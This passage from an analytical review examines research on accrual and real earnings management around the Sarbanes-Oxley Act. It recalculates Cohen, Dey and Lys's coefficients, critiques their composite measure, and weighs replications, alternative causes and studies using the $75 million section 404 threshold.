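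The measures also change little from year to year, which manipulation would not easily explain, though old firms may still manipulate more. A firm that puts off research to reach a target should later catch up or perform worse, so a normal or high figure should tend to follow a low one. Srivastava found instead that about two thirds of a firm's abnormal research spending carried over into the next year. The oldest firms were also the most profitable in their industries, which would be strange if they had gone without necessary research for decades.

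Roychowdhury's own data allow a similar reading. Firms with abnormally high production costs tended to have abnormally low discretionary expenses, with a correlation of −0.63. He suggests that managers do both at once to raise profit. But a maker of cheap unbranded goods, which spends most of its revenue on materials and little on advertising, would have the same combination every year without manipulating anything.

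To correct the models, Srivastava added the firm's size, past profitability, growth, sales in the following year and spending in the previous year. He also subtracted the figure for a firm of similar size and age in the same industry. With these corrections, the share of abnormal research spending that carried over fell from 67% to 11%. When he applied them to a study of companies whose auditors had resigned, the apparent difference in real earnings management between those companies and others disappeared.

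These corrections can also hide real manipulation, as Srivastava acknowledges. If a manager cuts research every year, last year's low spending makes this year's look normal. The formula also includes next year's sales, so if a research cut damages those sales, the formula will predict lower spending this year and the measure will understate the cut.

A stable strategy explains differences between firms better than it explains changes over time. If an old chemical company has always spent little on research, its strategy can't explain why it spent even less after 2002. Differences in strategy could still change a sample's average if the mix of old and young firms changed, as it may well have after so many internet companies failed.

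### False alarms and missed manipulation

According to the textbook chapter *Earnings management*, an ideal measure would detect manipulation when it is present and show nothing when it is absent. Researchers can check for false alarms by drawing firms at random. There is no special reason to expect more manipulation in a random sample than in other firms, so a test at the usual 5% level should give a positive result about one time in 20. To check for missed manipulation, researchers add a known amount to some firms' accounts and see whether the measure detects it.

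Cohen, Pandit and colleagues (2020) tested the common measures of real earnings management this way in *Measuring Real Activity Management*. (Daniel Cohen was also the first author of the 2008 study.) They found that the false alarm rate often differed from the intended rate, especially among firms with extreme performance or other extreme characteristics. Matching firms on performance generally reduced this problem but did not eliminate it in every setting. Neither the original nor the matched measures were consistently better at detecting planted manipulation of 1% to 10% of assets.

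*Detecting Earnings Management* compared models of accrual and real earnings management on the same 19,424 British firm-years, from 1991 to 2018. The researchers planted manipulation worth up to 10% of assets in 500 randomly chosen firm-years. The modified Jones model, an accrual model, recovered roughly the planted amount, and its estimates became statistically significant when that amount reached 3% of assets. The model of discretionary expenses overstated the amount by about 3.5% of assets, but its estimates varied so much that they became significant only at 7%. The production model indicated manipulation of 3.4% of assets when none had been planted.

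That last result is probably less serious than it sounds. Abnormal production costs in the British sample had a standard deviation of 41% of assets, so the average of 500 random firm-years would typically differ from zero by about 1.8% by chance alone. An error of 3.4% is less than twice that. The result for cash flow is also hard to interpret, because the researchers simulated discounts by raising sales and cash by the same amount, whereas Roychowdhury expects discounts to leave cash abnormally low for the level of sales.

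Even so, these amounts are large compared with what a manager may need. If the firm with the $2 million shortfall has assets of $500 million, the shortfall is 0.4% of assets. None of these measures could identify that firm. Researchers can hope to find manipulation only in the average of many firms, and only if the other causes of unusual costs cancel out. Accrual models also performed poorly in the original 1995 tests by Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney, which estimated the models from each firm's own history. They detected planted manipulation of 5% of assets less than 30% of the time.

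### Do firms with small profits really stand out?

In her Berkeley dissertation, *Re-Examining Real Earnings Management to Avoid Losses*, published as an article in 2021, Siriviriyakul returned to the setting Roychowdhury had studied. She found that apparent manipulators were no more common among firms with small profits than among firms with slightly higher or lower earnings. The abnormal figures also persisted from year to year, but the firms did not stay in the small-profit range. If a firm's costs look abnormal whether or not it narrowly avoided a loss that year, avoiding a loss is probably not the reason.

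She traces the original pattern to firms with extreme profits or losses, whose costs are persistently unusual. Because the residuals must average zero, these firms affect how abnormal other firms appear. This would help explain why Roychowdhury's figure for discretionary expenses shrank from 5.9% to 1.8% of assets when he compared suspect firms only with firms whose profits or losses were closer to zero.

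Siriviriyakul's new tests could not confirm that firms used real earnings management to avoid losses. But if the measures often miss manipulation, failing to find it is weak evidence that there was none. The British researchers also looked at firms that just reached an earnings target. They found signs of accrual manipulation and of some forms of real manipulation with every model they tried, including Srivastava's corrected ones.

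The better defence of the measures comes from periods when managers want a temporarily lower share price. *Evidence for the Existence of Downward Real-Activity Earnings Management* looks at the periods before share repurchases, management buyouts and share option awards to chief executives. Abnormal activity in these periods lowered earnings instead of raising them. It was much smaller or absent when the buyout was never completed or the chief executive did not expect the options. A difference in long-term strategy would not normally reverse just before a buyout, so here the measures do seem to reflect what managers wanted.

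### The corrections researchers use

A common correction for accruals is to add the firm's return on assets to the modified Jones model, or to match firms by return on assets, as Kothari and colleagues proposed in 2005. Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026) estimate a firm's true profitability by combining its reported earnings and cash flow with prior information, then use that estimate to derive its normal accruals. They show that their model is related to several extensions of the Jones model. They also cite a count of 93 earnings management studies in leading accounting journals between 2016 and 2020, so a change in the standard measure could affect much published work.

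Researchers have proposed corrections to Roychowdhury's measures of real earnings management, but the originals are still the most widely used, according to *Detecting Earnings Management*. Cohen, Pandit and colleagues recommend reporting both the original and the performance-matched measures, so that readers can see whether a result depends on the choice. Vorst (2016) counts a spending cut as suspicious only if the firm later reverses it. Siriviriyakul found this to be among the more effective corrections, but it will miss a manager who cancels a project for good.

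In *A Simple Approach to Better Distinguish Real Earnings Manipulation from Strategy Changes*, Christensen, Huffman and colleagues (2020) look for firms that show several abnormal profit-raising activities at once, together with other warning signs. They report that their measure outperforms the standard ones and that firms with high scores tend to perform worse later. Looking for several activities makes sense if managers rarely rely on one method, but a manager who only cuts research would be harder to catch.

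Studies of substitution have another problem, because the two measures they compare are not equally sensitive. Suppose a group of firms gives up accrual manipulation worth 4% of assets and cuts research spending by the same amount instead. In the British test, the modified Jones model could detect manipulation of that size, but the model of discretionary expenses could not. A researcher might therefore conclude that the firms had stopped managing their earnings.

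## What did Cohen, Dey and Lys find?

Cohen and colleagues applied these measures to American companies from 1987 to 2005. They concluded that accrual-based earnings management rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and then fell, while real earnings management fell before the Act and rose after it. Their numbers support the claim about accruals fairly well. They give weaker support to the claim about real earnings management, mainly because the combined measure behind it falls when a company cuts research spending, when it should rise.

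The figures below come from Cohen, Dey and Lys's June 2007 working paper. In the abstract of their 2008 article, they report the same pattern and add a result about stock options. In *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) call the study widely cited.

### Three periods and a trend line

The sample contains 87,217 firm-years from 8,157 companies outside the financial sector. Half of the observations have assets below $89 million, but a few very large firms raise the average to $1.4 billion. Firms were included only if they had complete data for every measure, which probably favoured successful ones. Cohen and colleagues expected this to make their test more conservative.

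Cohen, Dey and Lys divided the years into three periods: 1987 to 1999, the scandal years 2000 and 2001, and 2002 to 2005. The Act passed in July 2002, so part of that year came before it. The results did not change materially when they started the last period in 2003, or when they used quarterly data and defined the scandal period as July 2001 to June 2002.

For each measure, they estimated

average = a + b × (year − 1987) + c (in 2000 and 2001 only) + d (from 2002 only).

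Here b is the yearly trend, c is how far the scandal years lie from that trend, and d is how far the later years lie from it. The trend mostly reflects the years before 2000, so d compares the later years with that earlier pattern and does not measure the change from 2001 to 2002.

| Measure | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute discretionary accruals | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
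| Abnormal production costs | −0.040 | −0.002* | 0.008* | 0.032 |
| Abnormal discretionary expenses | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.008 | −0.011 |
| Abnormal cash flow | 0.022 | −0.003 | −0.007 | 0.007 |
| Composite real measure | −0.018 | −0.005 | 0.033 | 0.041 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Except for the composite, these are fractions of assets, so 0.027 means 2.7% of assets. The periods are easiest to compare when particular years are put into the formula. For accruals in 2001, it gives 0.053 + 14 × 0.003 + 0.027 = 0.122. The next table does this for three years. Its values are calculated from the coefficients above, not taken from the paper.

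| Measure | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute discretionary accruals | 0.089 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
| Abnormal production costs | −0.064 | −0.060 | −0.040 |
| Abnormal discretionary expenses | 0.088 | 0.106 | 0.097 |
| Abnormal cash flow | −0.014 | −0.027 | −0.019 |
| Composite real measure | −0.078 | −0.055 | −0.057 |

Because the coefficients are rounded, the levels could be off by almost 0.01, but the changes from 2001 to 2003 could be off by only 0.002.

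### The rise and fall of accruals

Absolute discretionary accruals rose from 8.9% of assets in 1999 to 12.2% in 2001, then fell to 8.6% in 2003, when the old trend would have put them at 10.1%. Cohen and colleagues found that accruals that raise profit grew about twice as much as those that lower it in the scandal years and shrank about three times as much after the Act, as they should under a law aimed at inflated profits.

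All but one of the firms involved in accounting scandals were in the top tenth for absolute discretionary accruals in 2000 and 2001, so the measure seems to respond to manipulation.

Discretionary accruals can also be large for reasons other than manipulation. Cohen and colleagues read the financial statements of 12 firms whose discretionary accruals exceeded 15% of assets. More than half had made large write-offs or restructuring charges, and the rest had merger costs or fast growth in inventory and unpaid customer bills. Capping the most extreme 1% of values at each end lowered the average for the whole period from 11% of assets to 6%, but did not change their conclusions.

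Write-offs were common when the internet boom ended. They lower profit, so they could explain the growth in profit-raising accruals only indirectly. If many firms in an industry write off assets, the formula predicts low accruals for every firm in that industry, which makes the accruals of firms without write-offs look suspiciously high.

Cohen and colleagues also controlled for economic growth. Discretionary accruals were larger when growth was slow, either because managers manipulate earnings more in bad times or because bad times distort accruals even in honest accounts. The fall in discretionary accruals after the Act was still significant after this adjustment, which suggests that the economic recovery alone did not cause it.

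### When did the composite real measure rise?

On the composite measure, real earnings management rose by 0.023 between 1999 and 2001 and then hardly moved. The rise came before the Act.

Cohen and colleagues nonetheless report a significant increase after the Act, because d is 0.041. This is an increase over the old trend line, which would have kept falling to −0.098 by 2003. A second regression, with controls for pay, company size and economic growth, has the same feature. It puts the composite 0.031 above trend in the scandal years and 0.032 above it after the Act. (These figures apply to firms whose executives had no bonus, options or shares.)

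This doesn't rule out substitution. In the cost model, a larger profit shortfall makes a manager use more of both methods, and many firms presumably had large shortfalls as the economy weakened in 2001. If the pressure then eased, real earnings management should have fallen along with accruals. Instead, it stayed at its scandal-year level while accruals fell by almost a third, which could mean that managers had come to rely on it more. But this argument works only if the composite measures real earnings management.

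### Why the composite is hard to read

Cohen and colleagues describe the composite as the sum of standardised production costs, discretionary expenses and cash flow. Standardising a measure means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the most variable measure doesn't dominate the sum. They added all three without reversing any signs. But real earnings management tends to leave discretionary expenses low, so cutting research lowers the composite, except to the extent that the cash saved offsets the drop.

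Take the gaps that Roychowdhury found at suspect firms: +5.0% of assets for production costs, −5.9% for discretionary expenses and −2.0% for cash flow. The standard deviations in Cohen and colleagues' sample are 31%, 58% and 35% of assets. Dividing each gap by its standard deviation and adding the results gives

0.16 − 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.

The firms with the best-known signs of real earnings management would score the same as a perfectly normal firm.

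The composite also doesn't match the paper's description of it. Given the correlations in the paper, the sum of the three standardised measures should have a standard deviation of about 1.3, but the paper gives 0.35. If the composite were built as described, the changes in its parts would have raised it by about 0.07 from 2001 to 2003, but the printed coefficients imply a fall of 0.002. Perhaps Cohen and colleagues standardised the measures in some other way. Whatever the reason, the separate measures are a better guide than the composite.

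### Production costs and spending taken separately

Abnormal production costs barely changed between 1999 and 2001, then rose by 2.0% of assets by 2003. Abnormal discretionary expenses rose until 2001 and then fell by 0.9% of assets. Both changes after 2001 are in the direction we would expect if firms were replacing accrual earnings management with real earnings management.

If a cut in spending counts as more manipulation, the sum of the two measures fell by 0.02 standard deviations from 1999 to 2001 and rose by 0.08 from 2001 to 2003. This corrected sum supports the claim of a shift after the Act better than the composite that Cohen and colleagues used. But the rise is small, and discretionary expenses were still higher in 2003 than in 1999.

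Only manufacturers can overproduce, so comparing them with other firms helps show whether overproduction raised abnormal production costs. After the Act, these costs rose more at manufacturers than at other firms. Overproduction can't explain the increase at other firms, but discounts could.

Cohen and colleagues' formulas also lack the constant that holds the averages at zero in Roychowdhury's. The averages can therefore move over time, but part of the movement may come from how well the formulas fit. Abnormal discretionary expenses average 8% of assets over the whole period because the formula predicts too little spending. The average American company can't have overspent by that much.

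Such an error can change as the mix of firms changes. Many young companies, which tend to look like overspenders, went public in the late 1990s and then failed. Average abnormal spending could have risen and fallen with them even if no manager at a surviving firm cut a budget. This explanation works less well for production costs, which follow sales more closely, and their increase is the paper's strongest evidence that real earnings management rose.

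### Do firms trade one method for the other?

Cohen and colleagues also found that discretionary accruals and the composite were negatively correlated, at −0.33, and took this as a sign that firms substitute one method for the other. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because accruals are profit minus cash flow. A firm with unusually high cash flow will tend to have low accruals whatever its managers intended. High cash flow also raises the composite, which makes the correlation more negative.

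They similarly read the negative correlations among the three real measures as evidence that firms switch between real methods. But the correlation of −0.24 between production costs and discretionary expenses suggests the opposite, because high production costs with low discretionary expenses would mean that a firm uses both methods at once. Roychowdhury read the same pattern this way.

### Firms that just reached a target

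Trends across all firms could have many causes, so Cohen and colleagues also looked at three groups of suspect firms: those with a profit between zero and 0.5% of assets, those whose profit exceeded last year's by no more than 0.5% of assets, and those that met the analysts' forecast or beat it by at most one cent per share. They used signed discretionary accruals for these firms because their managers would want to raise profit.

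| Target just reached | Accruals before the Act | Accruals after | Composite before | Composite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero profit | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.114 | 0.010 |
| Last year's profit | 0.048 | 0.029 | −0.103 | 0.004 |
| Analysts' forecast | 0.032 | 0.024 | −0.087 | −0.034 |

At firms suspected of managing earnings to reach a target, discretionary accruals fell by between a quarter and two fifths after the Act, depending on the target. These firms' accruals were higher than other firms' both before and after the Act, as one would expect if they had managed earnings. The fall is better evidence that accrual management declined than the trend for all firms, because it concerns profit-raising accruals at firms with a clear motive to use them.

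The composite rose in all three groups. For firms that just avoided a loss, the paper reports the difference as −0.214, but the two averages differ by −0.124, so someone probably swapped two digits. The paper compares the whole period from 1987 to 2001 with 2002 to 2005, so the comparison cannot show whether the rise began with the Act or in the scandal years.

More awkwardly, all three groups scored lower on the composite than other firms in both periods. Taken literally, this means that the firms most likely to have manipulated earnings used less real earnings management than other firms. But the lower scores may only mean that they spent less, given how the composite treats spending cuts.

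Several other figures in the paper are inconsistent. The composite averages +0.01 across the whole sample, but the regression implies a negative average in every year. After the Act, suspect firms that just avoided a loss scored 0.010, which the paper reports as below other firms, but the regression implies an average of about −0.06 for all firms. Absolute discretionary accruals average 11% of assets, but the regression implies averages above 9.2% only in 2000 and 2001. The subsample with pay data has 31,668 firm-years, but 2,018 firms can supply at most 28,252 over 14 years.

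Some of these may be misprints, or the results may come from different samples. An error in a, the starting level, would shift every year's value by the same amount without affecting the changes over time. It would not explain why the composite does not track its parts.

### The link with stock options

Cohen and colleagues also asked why accrual-based earnings management had grown before the Act. They suspected stock options, which let an executive buy shares at a fixed price and so become more valuable as the share price rises. In their data on chief executives and chief financial officers, options reached about 45% of total pay in 2001. Bonuses stayed at roughly 15% to 20% throughout.

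Companies had larger profit-raising accruals when their executives held more options that they could not yet exercise. Compared with the years before 2000, this link was about a third stronger in the scandal years and more than a third weaker after the Act. Options that executives could already exercise had no significant link with accruals. Cohen and colleagues take one possible explanation from earlier research. Executives may manage earnings to prepare for future share sales, and the options they can already exercise do little to predict those sales.

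Once the regression controls for pay, accruals no longer look unusually large in the scandal years. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the entire increase was related to equity-based pay. But the regression uses pay data, which exist only from 1992 and mostly for larger companies, so some of the scandal-year effect may have disappeared because the sample changed. Options also may not have caused the manipulation, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that some unidentified outside force affected both.

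The results for real earnings management are harder to follow. Companies whose executives held more unvested options scored lower on the composite measure, and this gap roughly halved after the Act. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that these executives turned to real methods. But these companies also had lower discretionary expenses in every period, which could mean they were using real methods all along. The composite counts lower discretionary expenses as less real earnings management.

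In the 2008 article, Cohen and colleagues found that companies that granted more options during the year had smaller profit-raising accruals, while those whose executives held more unexercised options from earlier years had larger ones. This makes sense if executives want the share price to be low when the company sets the exercise price of their new options, and high when they later sell their shares.

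### What Cohen and colleagues declined to claim

Cohen and colleagues say they cannot attribute the changes in earnings management solely to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because other things changed at the same time. Investors, auditors and regulators had become more watchful, and managers had seen what bad publicity and prosecution did to executives at the firms involved in the scandals. Any of these could have reduced accrual-based earnings management without a new law.

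Cohen, Dey and Lys don't claim to know whether total earnings management rose or fell. Their measures can't be added together because they have no common unit. The fall in absolute discretionary accruals, 3.6% of assets, includes accruals that lowered profit as well as those that raised it, and the composite measure of real earnings management isn't in dollars or percentages of assets. If every firm had stopped understating its provisions by $2 million and cut research by $2 million instead, the total would be unchanged, but these measures wouldn't show that.

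### Lowering the forecast instead

Managers can also meet the analysts' forecast by persuading the analysts to lower it, which affects neither the accounts nor the business. For example, a finance director hints in February that the quarter looks weak, analysts reduce their estimate from 50 cents per share to 47, and in April the company reports 48 and beats the forecast.

Bartov and Cohen (2007), in *Mechanisms to Meet/Beat Analyst Earnings Expectations in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Eras*, looked for such cases in 245,113 firm-quarters from 1987 to 2005. (Daniel Cohen co-wrote both studies.) For each quarter, they compared reported profit with the first forecast made after the previous quarter's results and the last forecast made before that quarter's results.

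From 1994 to mid-2001, 37.0% of the firms that would have missed the first forecast met or beat the last one, while only 8.5% of the firms that met or beat the first forecast missed the last. Bartov and Cohen argue that the two rates should be the same if analysts were only responding to news, so the gap of 28.5 percentage points suggests that managers were guiding forecasts down. After the Act, the gap narrowed to 23.1 points.

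The result depends on the comparison period. Compared with the whole period from 1987 to mid-2001, the gap widened by 4.4 points. Bartov and Cohen prefer the later starting date because analysts' forecasts became a common benchmark only in the mid-1990s, when services began publishing them on the internet. Their choice is reasonable, but it means they show a decline in forecast guidance only from an unusually high level.

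They then examined firms that had met or beaten the forecast, to see which methods were associated with doing so by a cent or less. After the Act, the association weakened for discretionary accruals and forecast guidance, but they found no significant change for real earnings management. A later draft, *The 'Numbers Game' in The Pre-and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Eras* (2008), reports the same result. Yet the abstract of the published article, Bartov and Cohen's *The "numbers game" in the pre- and post-Sarbanes-Oxley eras* (2009), reports an increase in real earnings management.

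The findings on accruals and guidance were the same in all three versions, so they are probably more robust. The 2007 measure of real earnings management had the same flaw as the composite. It added abnormal selling and administrative costs to abnormal production costs and gains on asset sales, so a spending cut counted as less manipulation. A better measure might well have shown an increase, but the result changed between drafts, so it is weak support for the earlier study.

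Bartov and Cohen's most useful finding may be that the share of firm-quarters in which a company met the forecast or beat it by no more than a cent fell from 26.8% before the scandals to 21.6% after the Act. Apparently, some firms that would once have just reached the target were now missing it, like the manager in the cost model who gives up when the checks become too strict.

This makes the comparison of suspect firms harder to interpret, because the Act may have changed which firms are in the group. Suppose 100 firms just reach their target, 50 by adjusting accruals and 50 by cutting research. The Act then makes adjusting accruals too risky, and the 50 firms that relied on it report a shortfall. Only the firms that cut research remain in the suspect group. The group's average accrual manipulation falls to zero and its average research cut doubles, although no firm has changed what it spends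 on research.

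## Has the finding held up, and was the law the cause?

Later studies confirm parts of what Cohen, Dey and Lys reported, but they disagree about both trends. Few can separate the effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act from those of everything else that happened to American companies in 2001 and 2002. There is reasonably good evidence, mostly from small firms, that the law restrained accruals, but much weaker evidence that it increased real earnings management.

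### The replication

Pincus and colleagues repeated the 2008 analysis, then varied the sample selection, model specifications and variable definitions. They also looked at the years after 2005, when the original data end. They describe their replication as a mixed success, and it supported many of the original conclusions. But the fall in accruals and the rise in real earnings management both depend on some of these research choices, so another careful researcher might not have found them.

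They also found that the trade-off between the two methods was weaker after the Act, and they warn against assuming that the methods are substitutes. This seems to count against the idea that the Act pushed managers from accrual to real earnings management.

This is less of a problem than it seems, because a law can shift every firm while making the trade-off between firms harder to see. In the cost model, suppose two managers each need 10 of extra profit. One has a lenient auditor (c_a = 1) and gets 2 of it from real actions. The other has a strict auditor (c_a = 3) and gets 4.3. A researcher comparing them would see a clear trade-off. Now suppose the Act raises c_a to 3 for the first manager and 3.5 for the second. They then get 4.3 and 4.7 from real actions. Both use more than before, but the difference between them has shrunk from 2.3 to 0.4.

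### A study that found the opposite

The most direct challenge comes from Espahbodi, Espahbodi, John and colleagues (2021), in *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*. They use data from 1996 to 2018, excluding the scandal years, and compare the years before the new rules with a short-term period ending in 2006 and a long-term period after that. After controlling for other influences on earnings management, they found that both methods fell in the short term, and that accrual-based earnings management later returned to its old level while real earnings management stayed lower.

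The long-term results are less clear than this summary suggests. Average accruals were significantly lower in the long-term period than before the rules, and the difference stopped being significant only when Espahbodi and colleagues added controls. The same is true of abnormal production costs. So accruals may have returned to their old level, or they may have stayed slightly lower without the regression detecting it. The long-term period also includes the 2008 financial crisis, when even unmanipulated accruals became harder to predict.

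Companies could plausibly have returned to old habits, though. Espahbodi and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Kedia and others, who found that companies stopped copying poor accounting practices in 2003 to 2005 and started again in 2006 to 2008, possibly because they feared the Act less.

Espahbodi and colleagues attribute the disagreement over real earnings management mainly to the formulas for normal costs. They added the five variables that Srivastava had recommended, including the previous year's figure. Without them, their measure based on selling and administrative expenses rose after the Act, as did both of their combined measures. The same data therefore show a rise or a fall depending on what counts as normal spending.

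These corrections can hide real manipulation, but they probably can't explain the whole reversal. Suppose firms cut spending by 2% of assets in 2003 and never restore it. If the corrected formula predicts that two thirds of last year's gap will continue, it will measure a cut of 2% in the first year and about 0.7% in each later year. The correction removes most of the increase in real earnings management but does not turn it into a decrease. Either the decrease was genuine or something else in the design produced it. One possible cause is that the combined measures are absolute values, which count overspending the same as underspending and would fall if firms' costs became easier to predict.

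The choice of comparison years also matters. Cohen and colleagues compared the later years with a trend that began in 1987, while Espahbodi and colleagues compared them with the late 1990s. The next table shows the second comparison, calculated from the coefficients in the 2007 working paper. The measure of real earnings management is abnormal production costs minus abnormal discretionary expenses, so a higher figure means more manipulation. All figures are percentages of assets.

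| Measure | 1996–1999 | 2001 | 2003–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute discretionary accruals | 8.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 |
| Real measure | −14.2 | −16.6 | −14.4 |

After the Act, both measures were about where they had been in the late 1990s. (Rounding in the coefficients could change the comparison by up to 0.4 points for accruals and 0.8 for the real measure.) Much of the change after 2001 was therefore a return to normal from the scandal years, when accruals were unusually high and the real measure was unusually low. Managers may have relied on accruals while auditors were lax, then gone back to their earlier mix. Alternatively, the boom may have filled the sample with young companies that spent heavily and had erratic accruals.

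The mix of firms might also explain some of the disagreement, so Espahbodi and colleagues repeated their analysis on a constant sample of 593 firms. They report that their results hold in alternative samples. Using a constant sample removes the effect of failed internet companies, but firms that last the whole period are unlikely to be typical.

### Firms close to a target

Averages across all firms include many firms with no particular reason to manipulate earnings. In his University of Georgia dissertation, *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior*, Wilson (2006) studied only firms that had just reached or just missed an earnings target. He estimated how well abnormal accruals, production costs and discretionary expenses predicted which side of the target a firm fell on, and whether this changed from 1987–2001 to 2003–2004.

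The link with accruals did not change for any of the three targets. High production costs became more closely linked to avoiding a loss and beating last year's profit, but not to beating the analysts' forecast. Wilson therefore found the increase in real earnings management but not the fall in accruals.

Bartov and Cohen's 2007 working paper used a similar design and found nearly the reverse for the analysts' forecast. The link with accruals weakened, and real earnings management did not change significantly. Neither study found that firms made more use of real methods to reach the forecast, but their results for accruals differ.

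Accruals could have changed even though the link did not. If the Act had made all managers near a target equally more cautious, firms on both sides of the target would have reported lower accruals, and the difference between them would have stayed the same. Two years of data after the Act is also limited evidence. But *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* reports a similar combination of more real earnings management and no matching improvement in the quality of discretionary accruals.

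This combination is a problem for the substitution account. If managers turned to real methods because accruals had become too risky, their use of accruals should have fallen. A rise in real methods without a fall in accruals suggests that managers were under more pressure to reach their targets.

### What else changed in 2001 and 2002

The Act applied to almost every listed company in the United States at once, so before-and-after comparisons have no group of similar companies that it did not cover. Litvak points out in *Defensive Management* that a test based only on American companies cannot rule out other causes.

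Several other causes are plausible. The cost model and the known flaws in the measures suggest how each would have affected the figures after 2002.

| Change | Measured accrual management | Measured real earnings management |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Down | Up, if managers still try to reach their targets |
| Recovery from the 2001 recession | Down | Down |
| Collapse of Arthur Andersen | Down | Up |
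| Publicity and tougher enforcement | Down | Up |
| Less valuable stock options | Down | Down |
| Exit of young, fast-growing firms | Down | Up |

Any of these causes would reduce measured accruals, so the fall alone is weak evidence of which one was responsible. The rise in real earnings management, if it happened, is stronger evidence.

The recession of March to November 2001 increased the pressure on managers and made honest accruals less predictable, and both effects should have faded as the economy recovered. Cohen and colleagues controlled for economic growth and still found a fall in accruals. The recovery doesn't explain the rise in production costs either. A slump leaves factories with unsold goods, so these costs should have peaked in 2001, but most of the rise came afterwards. Price competition from imports is a more promising explanation, since even without any manipulation it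 would lower revenue relative to costs, particularly at manufacturers.

Andersen's collapse forced its clients to find new auditors in 2002. A new auditor has no earlier decisions to defend and, that year, had good reason to be strict. But stricter audits of Andersen's former clients can't explain the whole fall in accruals, which was 3.6% of assets between 2001 and 2003. If Andersen had audited a fifth of the companies in the sample, their accruals would have had to fall by 18% of assets to produce that drop alone, when average accruals for all firms were only 12.2% of assets. The effect on other auditors is much harder to dismiss. They had just watched a large rival destroyed by its work for a client, and they might have become stricter even if Congress had done nothing.

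The effects of enforcement and publicity are hard to separate from those of the Act for a similar reason. In June 2002, a month before the Act, the SEC ordered the heads of nearly a thousand of the largest companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts. Prosecutors were also pursuing executives under older fraud laws. These pressures made it riskier to manage earnings through accruals but not through real actions, so they would be expected to produce the same shift that people attribute to the Act. Studies of trends across all listed companies therefore can't separate the effects of these pressures from those of the Act.

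Changes in executive pay probably affected accrual earnings management. Share prices fell sharply between 2000 and 2002, which left many stock options worthless and gave executives less to gain from reporting a higher profit. But a weaker motive should reduce both accrual and real earnings management, so this explanation fits the short-term results of Espahbodi and colleagues better than it fits a shift from one method to the other.

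The exit of young firms is the most troublesome explanation because it could produce both trends with no change in anyone's behaviour. The failure of many young companies would have lowered average abnormal spending and also average absolute accruals, since young companies' accruals tend to be erratic. Together, the two declines would look like a shift to real methods. The Act may even have contributed to these exits by making a stock-market listing more expensive.

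### The $75 million threshold

Researchers can find a control group for section 404, on internal controls, because the SEC did not apply it to every company at once. Companies with a public float (the market value of the shares held by outside investors) of $75 million or more had to comply first, from late 2004, while smaller companies could wait. A company with a float of $80 million is similar to one with $70 million, and both had lived through the same recession and scandals. If their accounts diverge once only the larger one has to comply, section 404 is the likely reason.

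Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this threshold and a second one, which let foreign companies below $700 million delay the auditor's opinion. He found that section 404 led companies to report earnings more conservatively, leaning towards lower profits. Compliance also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms. According to the forensic accounting firm Sequence Inc., an early working paper that used the same threshold showed that audit fees had effectively doubled.

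Companies can also move themselves across the threshold. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* finds that some firms near it temporarily lowered their market value in the quarters when it was measured, partly by managing earnings downward. The exempt group would then include some companies that had deliberately understated their profits. If anything, this would make the effect Iliev found look too small, since he found that companies that had to comply reported more conservative earnings.

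Other studies of small companies mostly agree with him about accruals. *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?* finds that reporting quality worsened significantly at exempt companies but not at larger ones. Section 404(a), which requires management's own assessment of controls, later applied to small companies too. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative...?* finds that their discretionary accruals and likelihood of material misstatements then fell more than those of slightly larger companies that were already complying. This is persuasive because the improvement came when the rule took effect, several years after the scandals.

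It is less clear whether the auditor's opinion under section 404(b) adds much to management's assessment. *Internal control and financial reporting quality of small firms* reports further gains at small companies that obtained the auditor's opinion even though the law didn't require it. But those companies may have been improving their accounts anyway.

Simple comparisons between complying and non-complying companies can mislead badly. Accounting Today's *SOX 404 Reduces Financial Misstatements* describes a study by Nagy in which non-complying companies had to reissue 20% of their financial reports, compared with 14.5% for complying companies. Much of the gap was due to other differences between the companies.

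The threshold studies also cannot measure the effect of most of the Act, because the certification rules, the criminal penalties and the new audit regulator applied to companies on both sides of the $75 million line from the start. The first section 404 reports came too late to explain a fall in accruals between 2001 and 2003, except through companies' preparations for them.

### Did section 404 lead firms to cut research?

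Iliev studied costs, earnings quality and share prices, none of which measures real earnings management. The closest evidence from the threshold is on research and investment, and it is mixed.

Gao and Zhang (2019), in *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies subject to section 404 produced significantly fewer patents than exempt ones, and that their patents received fewer citations from other patents. The effect was stronger at companies short of money or at high risk of lawsuits. But Albuquerque and Zhu (2018), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, found no reduction in investment or other risk-taking at small companies that had to comply. They also argue that the earlier studies that found a reduction could not separate the Act's effects from those of other events at the time.

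Both results could be right, since a company can spend as much as before and patent less. But even a clear fall in research would not establish that managers were managing earnings. A company short of money may cancel a project to pay for its new controls, with no earnings target in mind. Gao and Zhang found a stronger effect at such companies, which suggests that this explains at least part of the effect. The cuts would show real earnings management only if they were concentrated at companies that would otherwise have just missed a target.

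The compliance costs also make real earnings management harder to measure. Audit fees count towards discretionary expenses because they are administrative costs. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that companies losing their exemption in more recent years paid a median of $219,000 more in audit fees, a rise of 13%. At a company with $50 million of assets, that is 0.4% of assets. If the company also cut its research by $219,000 to reach a target, its total discretionary expenses would not change, so the cut would not show up in the usual measure. The problem would be worst in the early years of the Act, when compliance was most expensive.

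### Comparisons with foreign companies

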